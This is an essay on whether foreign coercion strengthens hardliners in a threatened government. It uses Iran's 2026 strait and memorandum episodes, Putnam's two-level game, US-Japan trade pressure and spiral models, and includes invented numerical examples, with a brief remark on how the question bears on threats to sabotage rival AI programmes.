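# Do Foreign Threats Strengthen Hardliners in the Threatened State?

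## The claim that threats help hardliners

Coercion is one state's attempt to change another's conduct by threatening or inflicting harm. It often targets a strategic programme, a project such as uranium enrichment that a government considers vital to its security. Officials in the threatened government usually already disagree about the programme. Some would accept limits on it in exchange for concessions, while others would refuse. Analysts disagree about which side a threat helps.

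Iran went through a shorter version of this in April 2026. On 28 February, during talks over Iran's nuclear programme, the United States and Israel had launched a war that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. A ceasefire paused the fighting, talks in Islamabad ended without a deal, and the US Navy began to blockade Iranian ports. Then, on 17 April, the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, announced that the strait was "completely open" to commercial ships. His full post, which the Greek newspaper Ta Nea printed in *Το Ιράν απειλεί με νέο κλείσιμο των Στενών του Ορμούζ* (2026), limited this to the remaining days of the ceasefire and to a route set by Iran's port authority. President Trump welcomed the news but added minutes later that the blockade would stay until Iran reached a deal,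 according to Fortune's *Iran says it fully reopens Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

Within a day, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a parallel military force that also holds political and economic power, reversed the announcement. Its navy declared the strait closed to ships of any nationality, and its gunboats fired on vessels that tried to pass. Two news agencies with ties to the IRGC publicly criticized the minister, and one of them, Tasnim, accused him of "a complete lack of tact in information dissemination", as Ma reported in *Iran's Hormuz whiplash highlights divide within regime as U.S. blockade tightens* (2026).

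The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, judged in its *Iran Update Special Report, April 18, 2026* that the IRGC probably wanted the closure to give it leverage over the United States and to show the rest of the regime who controlled the negotiations. The institute added that Mohammad Bagher Zolghadr, an IRGC veteran, had already complained that Araghchi exceeded his mandate in Islamabad by showing flexibility over Iran's armed allies in the region, and that senior figures in Tehran then called the delegation home. That account comes from Iran International, an outlet hostile to the regime, so it deserves some caution.

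People who hold that threats help hardliners expect this pattern. A foreign power applies pressure, a minister offers something, the pressure continues, and the minister's opponents at home say he conceded for nothing. After that, any concession looks like submission, and the people who propose one lose support. *Trump's war is a gift to Iran's hardliners*, a Responsible Statecraft essay from the first weeks of the war, took the argument further. It argued that a regime under attack depends on its most committed supporters, so its leaders reassure them with rhetoric, appointments and policies, while reformists and technocrats lose influence. The essay noted that this base is not small, since Saeed Jalili, the most hardline candidate in the 2024 presidential election, won more than 13 million votes in the runoff by the official count. The essay was a forecast, though, and Responsible Statecraft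 argues for a less military US foreign policy.

The rival claim starts from the premise that moderates are weak in quiet times. An official who wants to limit a prized programme has to ask colleagues to give up something valuable for a benefit that may never come. If refusing does no harm, he'll lose. Foreign pressure makes refusal harmful and gives him figures to show them. Iran is an example of this too. In June 2026 Tehran and Washington agreed on a memorandum of understanding to end the war. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, August 21, 2026* credited President Masoud Pezeshkian with persuading the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, to approve it, partly by stressing what the blockade was doing to the economy. eNCA's *'Pragmatists' vs 'hardliners'* (2026) reported US Vice President JD Vance's remark at the time that the pragmatists in Tehran "are winning the argument",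 and several outside analysts it cited agreed that the opponents of talks then lacked the power to stop them.

The memorandum had collapsed by August. Iranian officials blamed American bad faith, and the institute judged that the failure had weakened the camp that favoured concessions. So the same blockade may have helped the moderates win approval for an agreement and then helped their opponents when the agreement failed to bring relief. If that account is right, the effect of pressure on hardliners depends largely on whether the pressure is lifted when a government yields, which did not happen in April.

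### Who counts as a hardliner

A hardliner is a person or faction, in government or the wider political system, that opposes concessions to a foreign rival. A moderate is one that favours negotiated limits. When the dispute is over an AI programme, moderates include people who advocate restraint in AI development. Both terms describe attitudes to bargaining with a foreign power, so a moderate may still be harsh towards dissidents at home and may dislike the rival as much as any hardliner does.

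Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament and a former IRGC commander, is hard to classify as either a hardliner or a pragmatist. In April the Institute for the Study of War placed him among the pragmatists whom the IRGC had pushed aside. In June he led the talks with Vance, and in August he warned that Iran could not endure, whatever its military strength, if its people went hungry. On 1 December, according to The Times of Israel's *If we can't export oil, no one else can* (2026), he threatened that if Iran could not export oil, nobody else would. He may have changed his mind, been protecting himself against rivals at home, or wanted a deal all along and thought that threats would improve its terms. His public statements are consistent with all three explanations. Open Magazine's *Inside Iran's Power Struggle* described him and Araghchi as only comparatively moderate, given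 their own anti-Western rhetoric. Araghchi had declared the Strait of Hormuz open in April, but by late November he was insisting that Iran's demands be met before it reopened, according to Israel National News' *Iran insists demands must be met before Strait of Hormuz reopens*.

A faction can also be hard on one issue and flexible on another. The foreign ministry looked moderate next to the IRGC on shipping, but the two differed much less on uranium. On the day the IRGC reversed Araghchi's announcement, a deputy foreign minister, Saeed Khatibzadeh, told the Associated Press that handing Iran's 440 kilograms of enriched uranium to the United States was "a nonstarter".

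Hardliners also do not form a single bloc. The August update distinguished the circle around Ahmad Vahidi, the IRGC's commander, from the Paydari Front, an ultra-hardline faction. Vahidi's circle would accept an agreement that met Iran's demands in full, while the Paydari Front rejects any negotiation. Esmail Qaani, who heads the IRGC's foreign-operations arm, praised the negotiators in June. Even the regime's most loyal religious base divided over the deal, as Pourostad described in *Iran's Hard-Line Preachers Split Over Deal With Washington*. The term "hardliner" also applies in the United States, where some conservatives attacked the June accord.

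The phrase "strengthen hardliners" could mean that people who oppose concessions gain offices and votes, or that people already in office become less willing to concede. An observer who sorts officials into two camps only once, then counts how many from each camp hold office, will miss the second change.

### Kinds of pressure and kinds of result

Arguments on both sides often use "pressure" for several different acts. Four need separating, because they should work differently on a divided government.

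- A threat is a statement or signal that harm will follow unless the target does something or stops doing it. The harm lies in the future and the target can still avoid it. Trump's warning on 18 April that the ceasefire might lapse without an agreement by 22 April was a threat. A public threat gives hardliners an ultimatum to wave at anyone who wants to comply.
- A sanction is an economic penalty already in force. Its costs build up slowly and fall on traders, workers and the treasury, which gives officials who manage the economy a reason to complain. Its authors can lift it in return for a concession, or fail to.
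- Covert sabotage is secret damage to the programme itself, such as malicious software that wrecks machinery. The attacker doesn't admit it and the target may prefer to hide it. Where the public never hears of it, no minister has to be seen giving in.
- An open attack is the acknowledged use of force. Everyone sees it, it kills people, and it can remove the very leaders whose choices it was supposed to influence.

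Real cases can mix the four. The blockade of Iran drains revenue as a sanction does, but warships enforce it, and it ran alongside the threat of renewed bombing. A finding about one doesn't carry over to the others without an argument. For instance, evidence that bombing rallies a population doesn't show how a private warning affects a cabinet.

Foreign pressure may shift public opinion, so that more citizens back the government or its nuclear programme. It may also change who holds power, through appointments, purges, elections or a quiet change in whose approval is needed. Finally, it may change nuclear policy, such as how much the state enriches or whether it admits or expels inspectors. Any of these can change without the others. Authoritarian governments in particular can ignore a change in opinion for years, and a leadership that has grown more hardline can still sign an agreement if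 the alternative looks worse.

The second and third results diverged in Iran in 2026. During the war Vahidi reportedly pressed Pezeshkian into appointing Zolghadr as secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, which had become the country's main decision-maker. The Institute for the Study of War judged in July, and again in August, that Vahidi's faction was guiding negotiating policy. Yet in June the supreme leader had approved the memorandum, though he said he held a different view. Judged by appointments, the hardliners appeared to be winning that spring, although the signed agreement suggested otherwise.

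### Why the claim is hard to prove

Even if the hardliners did gain, it's a large step to say that a threat caused it, as the April episode shows. Araghchi's reversal has a simpler explanation than a factional coup. *Iran closes Strait of Hormuz over U.S. blockade and fires on ships* (Metz and Magdy, 2026) reports that Iran said it closed the strait because of the continuing blockade, which its security council called a violation of the ceasefire. On 17 April, a source in that council had warned that Iran would close the strait. Ma quoted Gregory Brew, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, who saw "miscommunication, not serious divisions" but added that the outcome fitted a longer trend towards military power.

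Saeid Golkar, a political scientist at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, traced whatever factional fight did take place to the death of Ali Khamenei, who had arbitrated between the factions. If he is right, the fight resulted from the killing of one man in an open attack, a much narrower cause than foreign threats. War, blockade, ultimatum and succession all came within two months, so their effects are hard to separate.

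Comparing many countries doesn't remove the difficulty, because states mostly threaten governments that are already resisting. In an invented set of 100 disputes over weapons programmes, moderates run the government in 60 and hardliners in 40, and the rival power threatens 30 of the hardline governments and none of the others. If the threats change nothing, hardliners will still be in charge in all 30 threatened states and in only 10 of the 70 unthreatened ones, about 14 per cent. The link between threats and hardliners would look very strong even though the threats had no effect. This distortion is called a selection effect, and it arises here because the threatened states already differed systematically from the others.

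Selection can also hide the success of threats. A government that expects punishment may drop its programme before anyone threatens it, and the record will show cooperation without coercion. Selection can make threats look more effective than they are, too, if leaders threaten only opponents who seem ready to give in. Because these biases run in different directions, a researcher can't correct for them simply by lowering the result by some amount.

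The people who describe the effects of threats have interests of their own. A moderate gains from telling foreigners that their threats help his opponents, whether or not it is true, because the warning may win him softer terms and makes him look like the one person worth dealing with. A moderate in real danger will say the same thing as one who is only bargaining. Actions that carry some risk or inconvenience are better evidence. Araghchi and Ghalibaf avoided any photograph with Vance in June, which suggests that they did fear how it would look at home. The government that makes the threats has the opposite motive, so Vance had good reason to announce that pressure was working. Hardliners claim support from whatever happens. In August the IRGC-linked agency Fars argued that conciliatory talk invites attack. After the Republicans lost the US midterm elections in November, hardliners demanded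 tougher terms because Washington looked weak, according to Gulf News' *Iran hardliners smell victory after Trump's midterm defeat*. If both a strong adversary and a weakened one embolden them, their confidence during a threat is poor evidence that the threat produced it.

The dispute now has practical consequences for artificial intelligence. Under a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states would deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. If such threats discredit the rival state's own advocates of restraint in AI development, the policy could speed up the projects it targets. It could work roughly as its proponents hope if the threats give those advocates an argument. There is no series of past AI cases to study, so the evidence has to come from nuclear programmes, sanctions and older rivalries.

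Each kind of evidence addresses a different part of the gap. Formal models work out what follows from stated assumptions, including when a threat's effect changes sign, but they can't establish that the assumptions hold in Tehran or Beijing. Survey experiments avoid the selection problem by giving randomly chosen groups different accounts of a foreign threat, but they measure what ordinary people say about an imagined crisis. Polls measure opinion among real populations in real crises, but they lack a comparable unthreatened population, and respondents are sometimes afraid to answer honestly. Cross-national statistics cover hundreds of cases, including obscure ones, but are fully exposed to the selection problem. Histories, especially those that draw on opened archives, can show who argued what in the room and which argument prevailed, but only for a handful of states whose governments have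 released the records.

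## How foreign pressure changes what a government can accept

To reach their June 2026 memorandum, Iran and the United States had to agree on terms, and President Pezeshkian had to persuade the supreme leader to accept them. The political scientist Robert Putnam built a theory of diplomacy on this double requirement in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). In his two-level game, a leader sits at one table with foreign counterparts and at another with the people at home whose consent he needs, such as legislators, ministries and interest groups. A concession that makes sense in the foreign talks may ruin him politically at home.

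Putnam divides the process into two stages. At Level I, the negotiators reach a tentative agreement, and at Level II, each side's constituents decide whether to ratify it. The stages overlap in practice, because negotiators consult people at home during the talks and drop proposals they expect to fail there. Both sides must ratify the same text, so constituents can't amend it without reopening the talks and have to choose between that deal and no deal.

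A government's win-set is the set of agreements that would win the necessary approval at home. A deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap. Britain and Argentina negotiated for years before the Falklands War of 1982, but one side or the other rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons. Putnam judges that war became virtually inevitable once it was clear that their win-sets did not overlap.

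Ratification here covers any decision that an agreement needs before it can take effect, whether or not anyone votes. Labour unions can refuse to ratify an austerity programme by withholding cooperation. Under the prevailing interpretation of Japan's constitution in 1930, the military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty. Putnam asks only that analysts can convert different kinds of power into a common unit, which can be called faction weight, a faction's share of the power to approve or block an agreement. An autocrat's win-set therefore depends on whoever can stop him. If the factional reading of April 2026 is right, the IRGC refused to ratify Araghchi's announcement when its gunboats fired on ships in the strait.

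### What makes a win-set larger or smaller

The size of a government's win-set depends heavily on how much its constituents would suffer if talks failed. Those who would suffer little can reject most offers, which makes the win-set small. A threat makes failure more harmful to them. Taken alone, this part of the theory supports the case for pressure, since a government facing sanctions or bombing should accept terms that it would otherwise refuse.

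Foreign pressure hurts some domestic groups more than others, and only some of that harm affects the outcome. Putnam recommends aiming trade retaliation at the uncommitted, because free traders already agree with the foreign demand and confirmed protectionists won't change their minds. By the same logic, a sanction that ruins a moderate's supporters gains nothing, because the moderate already favoured the demand.

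Institutions also affect the size of a win-set. The US Constitution lets 34 of 100 senators block a treaty, which leaves American presidents with a smaller win-set than a simple majority rule would. Leaders who can ignore domestic pressure have larger win-sets. Negotiators also change their own win-sets. The Carter White House offered public works projects, among other inducements, to win over senators who were wavering on the Panama Canal treaty. A leader may instead rally his public against the other side to show resolve, but Putnam warns that this can harden attitudes permanently and prevent a later compromise.

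Politicising an issue often shrinks the win-set, because it tends to involve groups that worry less about the consequences of no agreement. Putnam believes this happened on both sides of the Panama Canal talks. He also cites the secret American arrangement to trade arms to Iran for hostages. Both governments seem to have wanted it, but the negotiations collapsed as soon as they became public. Professional diplomats prize secrecy for this reason. President Woodrow Wilson took the opposite approach in 1919, when he toured the United States to bring more people into the argument over the Versailles Treaty, and he lost.

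### Why it matters whether domestic interests conflict

In what Putnam calls a homogeneous conflict, people at home want the same thing but disagree about how much to risk for it. Hawks and doves in Washington both wanted deeper cuts in Soviet missiles, but hawks were more willing to let the talks fail. Putnam puts the SALT arms talks, the Panama Canal negotiations and the Arab-Israeli conflict in this group. In such disputes, hard-line opposition at home makes an agreement less likely, and neither government finds much sympathy for its demands in the other country.

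In a heterogeneous conflict, people within a country want different things. For example, a plan to stimulate several economies at once may go too far for bankers and not far enough for unions. A foreign government can then find silent allies there and may benefit from the division.

Putnam gives an example with two possible agreements, A and B, in which a more divided country can accept more deals. Of the constituents, 45 per cent like A but would rather have no agreement than B, and another 45 per cent like B but would rather have no agreement than A. The remaining 10 per cent prefer B but would accept either. Each agreement would get 55 per cent against no agreement, so both are in the win-set. If 90 per cent instead liked A and rejected B, only A would pass.

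In a dispute over a strategic programme, the effect of foreign pressure depends heavily on what the moderates want. A moderate who would like limits for his own reasons, perhaps because the programme drains the budget, can use the pressure to win an argument he was already making. But if he values the programme as highly as his rivals do and only fears the consequences of keeping it, his case for a deal rests entirely on the foreign threat, and opponents can easily portray him as repeating it.

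### Pressure that helps: the Bonn summit

Putnam calls foreign pressure that shifts the domestic political balance "reverberation", and his main example is the 1978 economic summit at Bonn. The United States and weaker economies wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate growth. The Germans and Japanese resented what they saw as a bailout for spendthrifts, and complained about American appetite for imported oil. At Bonn, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt promised extra stimulus worth 1 per cent of West Germany's national product, Japan pledged new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The three governments kept almost all of these promises.

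Schmidt acted reluctant to the end, but according to Putnam he privately favoured the stimulus and "let himself be pushed". Officials in his own office, the Economics Ministry, his party and the unions wanted it but had little hope of overcoming the Finance Ministry, the Free Democrats in his coalition and the central bank. In Tokyo, the trade ministry and its allies used American demands as one of their main arguments against the Ministry of Finance. An official there attributed the result to "seventy percent foreign pressure, 30 percent internal politics". American negotiators also occasionally invited foreign counterparts to press Washington harder over oil.

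In each country, a faction that was initially outnumbered already supported the change. Putnam concludes that these factions needed foreign pressure to win, but that the pressure would have failed without their support. He admits that it is hard to know what would have happened without the summit.

He gives two reasons why reverberation might occur among self-interested people. Offending foreigners can do harm over time, especially to exposed firms such as international banks. Foreign opinion can also persuade people who are unsure. One German official came to support the stimulus because "even the Bank for International Settlements", an organisation of cautious central bankers, had endorsed it.

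Bonn is a favourable case for foreign pressure, because the governments were allies and none was threatening to attack another. The summit also involved what Putnam calls synergistic linkage, in which a foreign deal gives domestic groups an option they couldn't obtain by themselves, such as faster export growth. A threat on its own gives the target's moderates no such benefit.

### Pressure that backfires

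Reverberation can also be negative, when foreign pressure causes a domestic backlash that shrinks the target's win-set. Putnam devotes only one paragraph to this, but much of the later argument depends on two conjectures in it.

He suggests that backlash is probably rarer than helpful reverberation, because foreigners tend to avoid public pressure when they recognise it would be counterproductive. This argument depends on governments choosing when to apply pressure, so it doesn't show how pressure would work where they have held back. In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes, public pressure would backfire in 50. Foreign governments foresee 40 of those and keep quiet. They press in the other 60, and only 10 of these attempts backfire, or 17 per cent. That record might suggest that backlash is uncommon, although it would have occurred half the time if governments had pressed in every dispute.

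The conjecture also assumes that governments can foresee backlash well, and Putnam himself gives reason to doubt that. He cites a study by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which found that decision makers in crises seldom tried to assess the other side's internal politics and did "pretty miserably" when they tried. He adds that American officials in 1978 mostly missed Schmidt's strategy. Governments also threaten rivals to please their own voters, and they may do so even when they expect a backlash abroad.

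Putnam also conjectures that pressure is more likely to backfire when people in the target state see its source as an adversary. He draws this from cognitive balance theory, which holds that people try to keep their attitudes consistent. Someone who distrusts a foreign government will tend to distrust whatever it recommends and think less of a compatriot who recommends the same thing. Putnam expects persuasion like that at Bonn to be more common between countries with close relations, and more common in economic than in military matters. If he is right, the best-documented successes of foreign pressure come from the conditions least like a nuclear dispute between enemies. He tests neither conjecture, and says that the effect of foreign pressure is difficult to predict.

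### When American pressure worked on Japan

American trade disputes with Japan offer a partial test, because the United States pressed Japan on many issues. The Japanese call such foreign pressure *gaiatsu*. *Two-level games and bargaining outcomes* (Schoppa 1993) examines the Structural Impediments Initiative, talks that began in 1989 in which the United States sought changes deep inside the Japanese economy. Under a separate law, the United States also threatened sanctions against countries that it judged unfair traders.

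Schoppa's *Bargaining with Japan* (1997) compared five disputes from these US-Japan talks. Washington won concessions on retail distribution but made little headway against the *keiretsu*, Japan's networks of affiliated firms. The relative power of the two countries can't explain the difference, because it was the same in both disputes.

Schoppa traces the difference to domestic politics and identifies two ways a foreign negotiator can reshape them. One is to expand participation by bringing in people who previously had no say. He argues that this works best where a small group has controlled the decision and support for the foreign demand already exists outside that group. The other is to promote a particular solution to a problem that the target country already recognises as its own.

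Retailing met the first condition. A Japanese law let small shopkeepers obstruct large stores, and delays of seven or eight years between announcing a store and opening it were not unusual. The trade ministry had long wanted looser rules, but the shopkeepers had too much political power. American negotiators presented themselves as champions of the Japanese consumer. They also gave the US Council of Economic Advisers equal rank in their delegation so that its Japanese counterpart, a sympathetic agency, would get equal rank in Japan's.

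Putnam argues that politicising an issue shrinks the win-set, the range of agreements a government can get approved at home. American pressure on Japan over retailing seems to have had the opposite effect. These can both be true if the effect depends on who gets drawn into the dispute. In Japan, they included shoppers who stood to gain from the American demand. In the Panama dispute, Putnam thinks, publicity drew in people who cared less about losing the treaty. Pressure on a weapons programme would work as it did in Japanese retailing only if the public wanted limits more than the officials did.

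Even successful pressure caused resentment. Schoppa noted that resentment of *gaiatsu* (foreign pressure) was growing, and that Ministry of Finance officials in particular disliked the interference. By the mid-1990s the method had largely stopped working. Schoppa (1999), in *The Social Context in Coercive International Bargaining*, found that Japan had been the major trading partner most responsive to American pressure until the early 1990s. When he compared demands of the same type, he found that the Clinton administration achieved less than its predecessors in every category. In May 1995 it threatened prohibitive tariffs on $6 billion of luxury cars unless Japan accepted firm numerical targets for cars and parts, and Japan refused to put numbers in the deal.

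Schoppa's explanation was that Japanese officials had stopped seeing American pressure as legitimate. They no longer thought of Japan as the junior partner once the Soviet threat had ended. New world trade rules gave them a lawful alternative to bilateral bargaining. They had also lost trust in American promises after Washington treated a market-share goal for semiconductors and private purchasing forecasts for car parts as binding commitments. Schoppa illustrated why legitimacy matters with an example from research on bargaining, in which an employee with a grievance is likely to get further by threatening to complain to the company's president than by threatening to sabotage the production line.

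Japan's economy had also grown much stronger relative to America's, which is a simpler explanation for the change in Japan's response. Schoppa replied that this growth was gradual while the change was sudden. That is reasonable, but the end of the Cold War, the new trade rules and the disputes over numerical targets all came within about five years, and their effects are hard to separate with so few cases. His findings still fit Putnam's conjecture about adversaries. If pressure from an ally loses its effect when officials come to resent it, pressure from an enemy should be even less effective.

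### A worked example

An invented example shows how a threat can enlarge a win-set or shrink it. A faction in the threatened state accepts a deal if

v + p·c ≥ s

Here v is what the deal would be worth to the faction without any threat, and p is the chance that the rival carries out its threat if there is no deal. The faction would lose c if that happened, so p·c is the expected harm that the deal averts. The last term, s, is what the faction loses when others see it give in to a threat. The units are arbitrary.

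In this example, hardliners have a weight of 40 and value the original deal at −3, a swing group with a weight of 35 values it at 1, and moderates with a weight of 25 value it at 3. A deal needs support from factions with more than half of the total weight. The rival would also like a harsher deal, worth 2 less to every faction. Its threat could be a 50 per cent chance of damage of 4, so p·c is 2. If the rival makes the threat privately, s is 0 because nobody sees anyone yield, but if it makes the threat openly, s is 4.

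The table gives each faction's net score, v + p·c − s. A faction accepts if its score is zero or more.

| Faction (weight) | Original deal, no threat | Harsher deal, no threat | Harsher deal, private threat | Original deal, open threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardliners (40) | −3 | −5 | −3 | −5 |
| Swing group (35) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Moderates (25) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Weight in favour | 60 | 25 | 60 | 25 |

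Without a threat, the government can approve the original deal but not the harsher one. The private threat makes the harsher deal acceptable because the swing group now prefers it to the risk of damage. The open threat carries the same expected harm, but the original deal loses its majority, with only the moderates still in favour. In general, a threat helps when p·c is greater than s for the groups whose votes decide the matter, and hurts when s is greater.

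A larger open threat could still work. If p·c rose to 5 and s stayed at 4, the swing group would accept the original deal again. But s may rise too, since a more brutal ultimatum makes compliance look more humiliating. A private threat may be hard to believe because no one else has heard it, a problem studied in formal models, and a low p would cancel much of its advantage.

The inequality also assumes that the harm stops if the target accepts the deal. If the rival would still inflict it with probability q, the benefit of yielding falls to (p − q)·c. When p and q are equal, the threat gives nobody a reason to accept, but the downside of yielding remains. The collapse of the Iranian memorandum fits this case if Iranian officials came to believe that concessions would not bring relief.

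Some factions gain from conflict, so their c is negative. A military organisation, for example, may expect more money and authority in a confrontation. If the hardliners' c is −4 and p is one half, the private threat lowers their score on the original deal from −3 to −5. This doesn't change the outcome under majority rule, because they were already opposed. Under a two-thirds rule, the deal can't pass without them, and a more credible threat lowers their score further.

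A crisis can also change the groups' weights. Suppose it raises the hardliners' weight to 55 and cuts the swing group's to 25 and the moderates' to 20. Under a private threat, the swing group and the moderates still support the original deal, and like it more than before, but their combined weight is now only 45, so the deal fails. Zolghadr's appointment to Iran's security council is the kind of event that would shift weights in this way.

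### How weakness at home can strengthen a negotiator

A small win-set, meaning a narrow range of deals that could win approval at home, can help a negotiator. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that "the power of a negotiator often rests on a manifest inability to make concessions". Later writers say a negotiator has tied hands when he can credibly claim that opponents at home will accept no further concessions. The other side must then choose between his terms and no deal.

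Carter's government used the tactic over the Panama Canal. Putnam recounts that the Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that any treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators. Carter wrote to Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would seriously threaten ratification. In the 1954 talks over Trieste, which Italy and Yugoslavia both claimed, the weak Italian government said it might lose the next election unless it gained something from the talks. The British negotiator recalled that this argument almost always worked.

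The worked example shows both the gain and the danger. The original deal is 0 on a scale of harshness, and the harsher deal is 2. Each step up the scale makes every faction one unit worse off. The threatening government also has opponents at home, who will reject anything softer than −2.

| Situation in the threatened state | Harshest deal it can approve | Deals both sides can approve |
|---|---|---|
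| No threat | 1 | −2 to 1 |
| Private threat (s = 0) | 3 | −2 to 3 |
| Open threat (s = 4) | −1 | −2 to −1 |
| Open threat, angrier public (s = 6) | −3 | none |

Under the private threat, the target may have to accept terms as harsh as 3. The open threat limits what it can accept, so the rival can get nothing harsher than −1, a softer deal than it could have had without threatening. If the penalty for yielding rises a little more, the win-sets no longer overlap and the talks fail. A backlash that the target partly encouraged therefore looks useful to it until the backlash prevents an agreement. Putnam makes the same point with a diagram in which one side, emboldened by its success, shrinks its win-set until no deal is possible.

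The threatening government can also point to constraints at home. If its legislators insist on at least 0 and s is 4, no deal is acceptable to both sides, although either side's constraint alone would have left room for one. Schelling's argument is simplest when only one side is constrained. Later game theorists, including Ahmer Tarar in 2001, modelled bargaining in which both leaders face constraints at home.

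Case studies suggest that the tactic seldom works. *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), edited by Evans, Jacobson and Putnam, collected eleven studies of the two-level game on subjects from nuclear disarmament to human rights and trade. According to Schoppa's summary, Peter Evans concluded that neither tying hands nor manipulating information about what one's own side would ratify is likely to work often. He was more hopeful about collusion between chief negotiators when one of them is more dovish than his own constituents, which is roughly the position of a moderate minister who wants a deal and needs the foreign government's help to sell it at home. His conclusions rest on a small number of selected cases, so they are better evidence that the tactic often fails than of how often it fails.

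### Why a foreign government may ignore a real warning

A minister who is only bargaining will also warn that threats are strengthening his hardliners. In the example, if his cost of yielding is really 0 but the rival believes it is 4, he gains four steps. Putnam observes that negotiators have an incentive to understate their win-sets, and that such claims are somewhat plausible because each negotiator knows his own politics better than outsiders do. The foreign government knows about this incentive. It also has a motive to pretend to doubt that the minister can deliver, since it can then ask for more in compensation.

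A minister's warning that hardliners will block a deal may be only weak evidence that they can. Suppose, hypothetically, that hardliners can block a deal in 30 of 100 negotiations. Ministers give the warning in all 30, and they bluff in 56 of the other 70. A foreign government that hears the warning should raise its estimate of the chance that hardliners can block the deal only from 30 per cent to about 35 per cent.

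If the rival assumes that s is 0 when it is really 4, it will press for a deal at 2 or 3 and the swing group will refuse, even though both sides could have approved a deal at −1. The refusal then looks like bad faith. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, when a leader chooses to break his word, from involuntary defection, when people at home prevent him from keeping it. He notes that outsiders may struggle to tell them apart, and that a leader may disguise a voluntary defection as an involuntary one.

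A negotiator can make a warning more believable with evidence that is hard to fake. Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to Germany, and Carter then discussed his own political problems with Schmidt at length. This helped convince Schmidt that freeing oil prices at once was impossible but doing it by 1981 was feasible. A leader may also submit a trial agreement for approval at home and let it fail.

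These methods suit democracies best. Putnam, following Schelling, notes that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship are less able to claim credibly that domestic pressure rules out a bad deal. A secretive regime can contain factions with the power to veto a deal, yet have no senator to send abroad or public vote to lose as proof. Its moderates may therefore struggle most to show that hardliners could block a deal when that risk is greatest.

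## How hardliners and moderates in rival states affect each other

A government that threatens a rival has its own hardliners and moderates, and the rival's reaction can change which side wins the next policy debate. The two best-known theories of threats leave this out because they treat each state as a single actor.

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

The political scientist Robert Jervis compared the two theories in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the deterrence model, the danger comes from an aggressive state whose leaders look for signs of weakness. They take a concession on a small issue as evidence that their opponent will give way on a large one. In this model, a state should make firm threats and stand by them, even when little is at stake.

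In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe. Each takes defensive measures, and the other mistakes them for preparations to attack and responds in kind. Threats add to the fear, so the model implies that a state should reassure its rival, for instance with a limited concession that the rival can reciprocate.

When a government reads too much hostility into a threat, it does so because it knows its own intentions are defensive and assumes the other side knows this too. Suppose officials in state B think there is a 30 per cent chance that state A is an aggressor. An aggressor would threaten them in 90 cases out of 100, and a frightened state would do so in 60. A threat should raise their estimate only to about 39 per cent. But if they wrongly believe that a frightened state would threaten them in 10 cases out of 100, the same threat raises it to 79 per cent.

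Jervis argued that each model suits a different kind of opponent. Reassuring an aggressor invites further demands, while threatening a frightened state gives it a reason to arm. A government therefore needs to know what its rival wants before it can choose between them, but its own officials usually disagree about that.

### A spiral without a misreading

A threat can also change what the rival wants. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, argued that analysts often overlook how a military policy affects the adversary's basic goals, and so recommend the wrong policy. A policy can change those goals by changing who sets them. If one state's hard-line policy helps hardliners in the rival state win the policy debate there, the rival can become more hostile even though no leader misjudged the other side.

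Such a loop between the two states is harder to stop than the spiral Jervis described. Better information might correct the misreading in that spiral, but here the new fear is accurate because the people now in charge are less willing to compromise.

1. A threatens B over a weapons programme. B's hardliners had said all along that A was hostile, and undecided colleagues begin to take them more seriously.
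2. B's moderates had said that A would bargain fairly. They lose credibility, and any compromise they propose becomes harder to defend. Gottfried and Trager (2016), in *A Preference for War*, found evidence for this step in a survey experiment, where a foreign leader's aggressive rhetoric made compromise less valuable politically to leaders at home.
3. B speeds up the programme or issues a threat of its own.
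4. A's hardliners had predicted that B would never accept limits, and B's response seems to prove them right. A's moderates, who had asked for patience, lose ground in turn.
5. A makes a harsher threat, which starts the process again.

The feedback between hardliners in rival states can eventually stop. Suppose A's first threat adds 10 points to the faction weight of B's hardliners, and every 10 points that hardliners gain in one state add 6 points in the other. The gains shrink with each round and level off at about 16 points in B and 9 in A. The total gain in B is over 50% larger than the gain from the first threat alone, and it could be enough for the moderates to lose their majority. If every 10 points in one state added 10 in the other, the gains would continue until they reached the limits of the political system.

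### What keeps the loop going and what breaks it

The loop works only if some people in both states are undecided and treat the rival's behaviour as evidence, since a threat won't change the position of people whose minds are made up. Policy must also depend on whether hardliners or moderates win the argument, and B's response must be something that A's officials notice and fear. A secret slowdown in B would not help A's moderates, because nobody in A could cite it.

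The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a threat supports the hardliners' predictions. A threat does so only if the moderates had predicted something else. A moderate who promised that A would never threaten B has been proved wrong. But a moderate may have warned that A would threaten B if the programme continued and would stop if B accepted limits. The threat is then no better evidence for the hardliners' view than for his own.

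Which view holds depends on whether A eases the pressure after B makes a concession. If A does so promptly and visibly, B's moderates can point out that they predicted it, and the next concession becomes easier to defend. The United States did not ease its pressure after Araghchi's announcement in April 2026.

A leader can also break the loop by refusing to respond, if he is secure enough to ignore his hardliners for a while. The risk is that his hardliners are right and A is the aggressor described by the deterrence model, in which case his restraint will look like weakness.

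### Tacit alliances between moderates

The same links between rival states can also help moderates. Putnam noted that a government may find silent allies in a divided rival state who never have to contact it. The government and these allies can help each other by giving each other something to show at home.

Putnam also quotes Snyder and Diesing's advice for two situations. If a coercive government depends on a few wavering members, a compromise offer that suits them may split the coalition and produce a more flexible one. If the rival is already accommodating but its "soft-line coalition" is tenuous, a coercive strategy needs care because it could give hardliners the majority. A threat that is sensible against one cabinet could therefore backfire against another. Governments in crises seldom know enough about a rival's internal politics to apply this advice.

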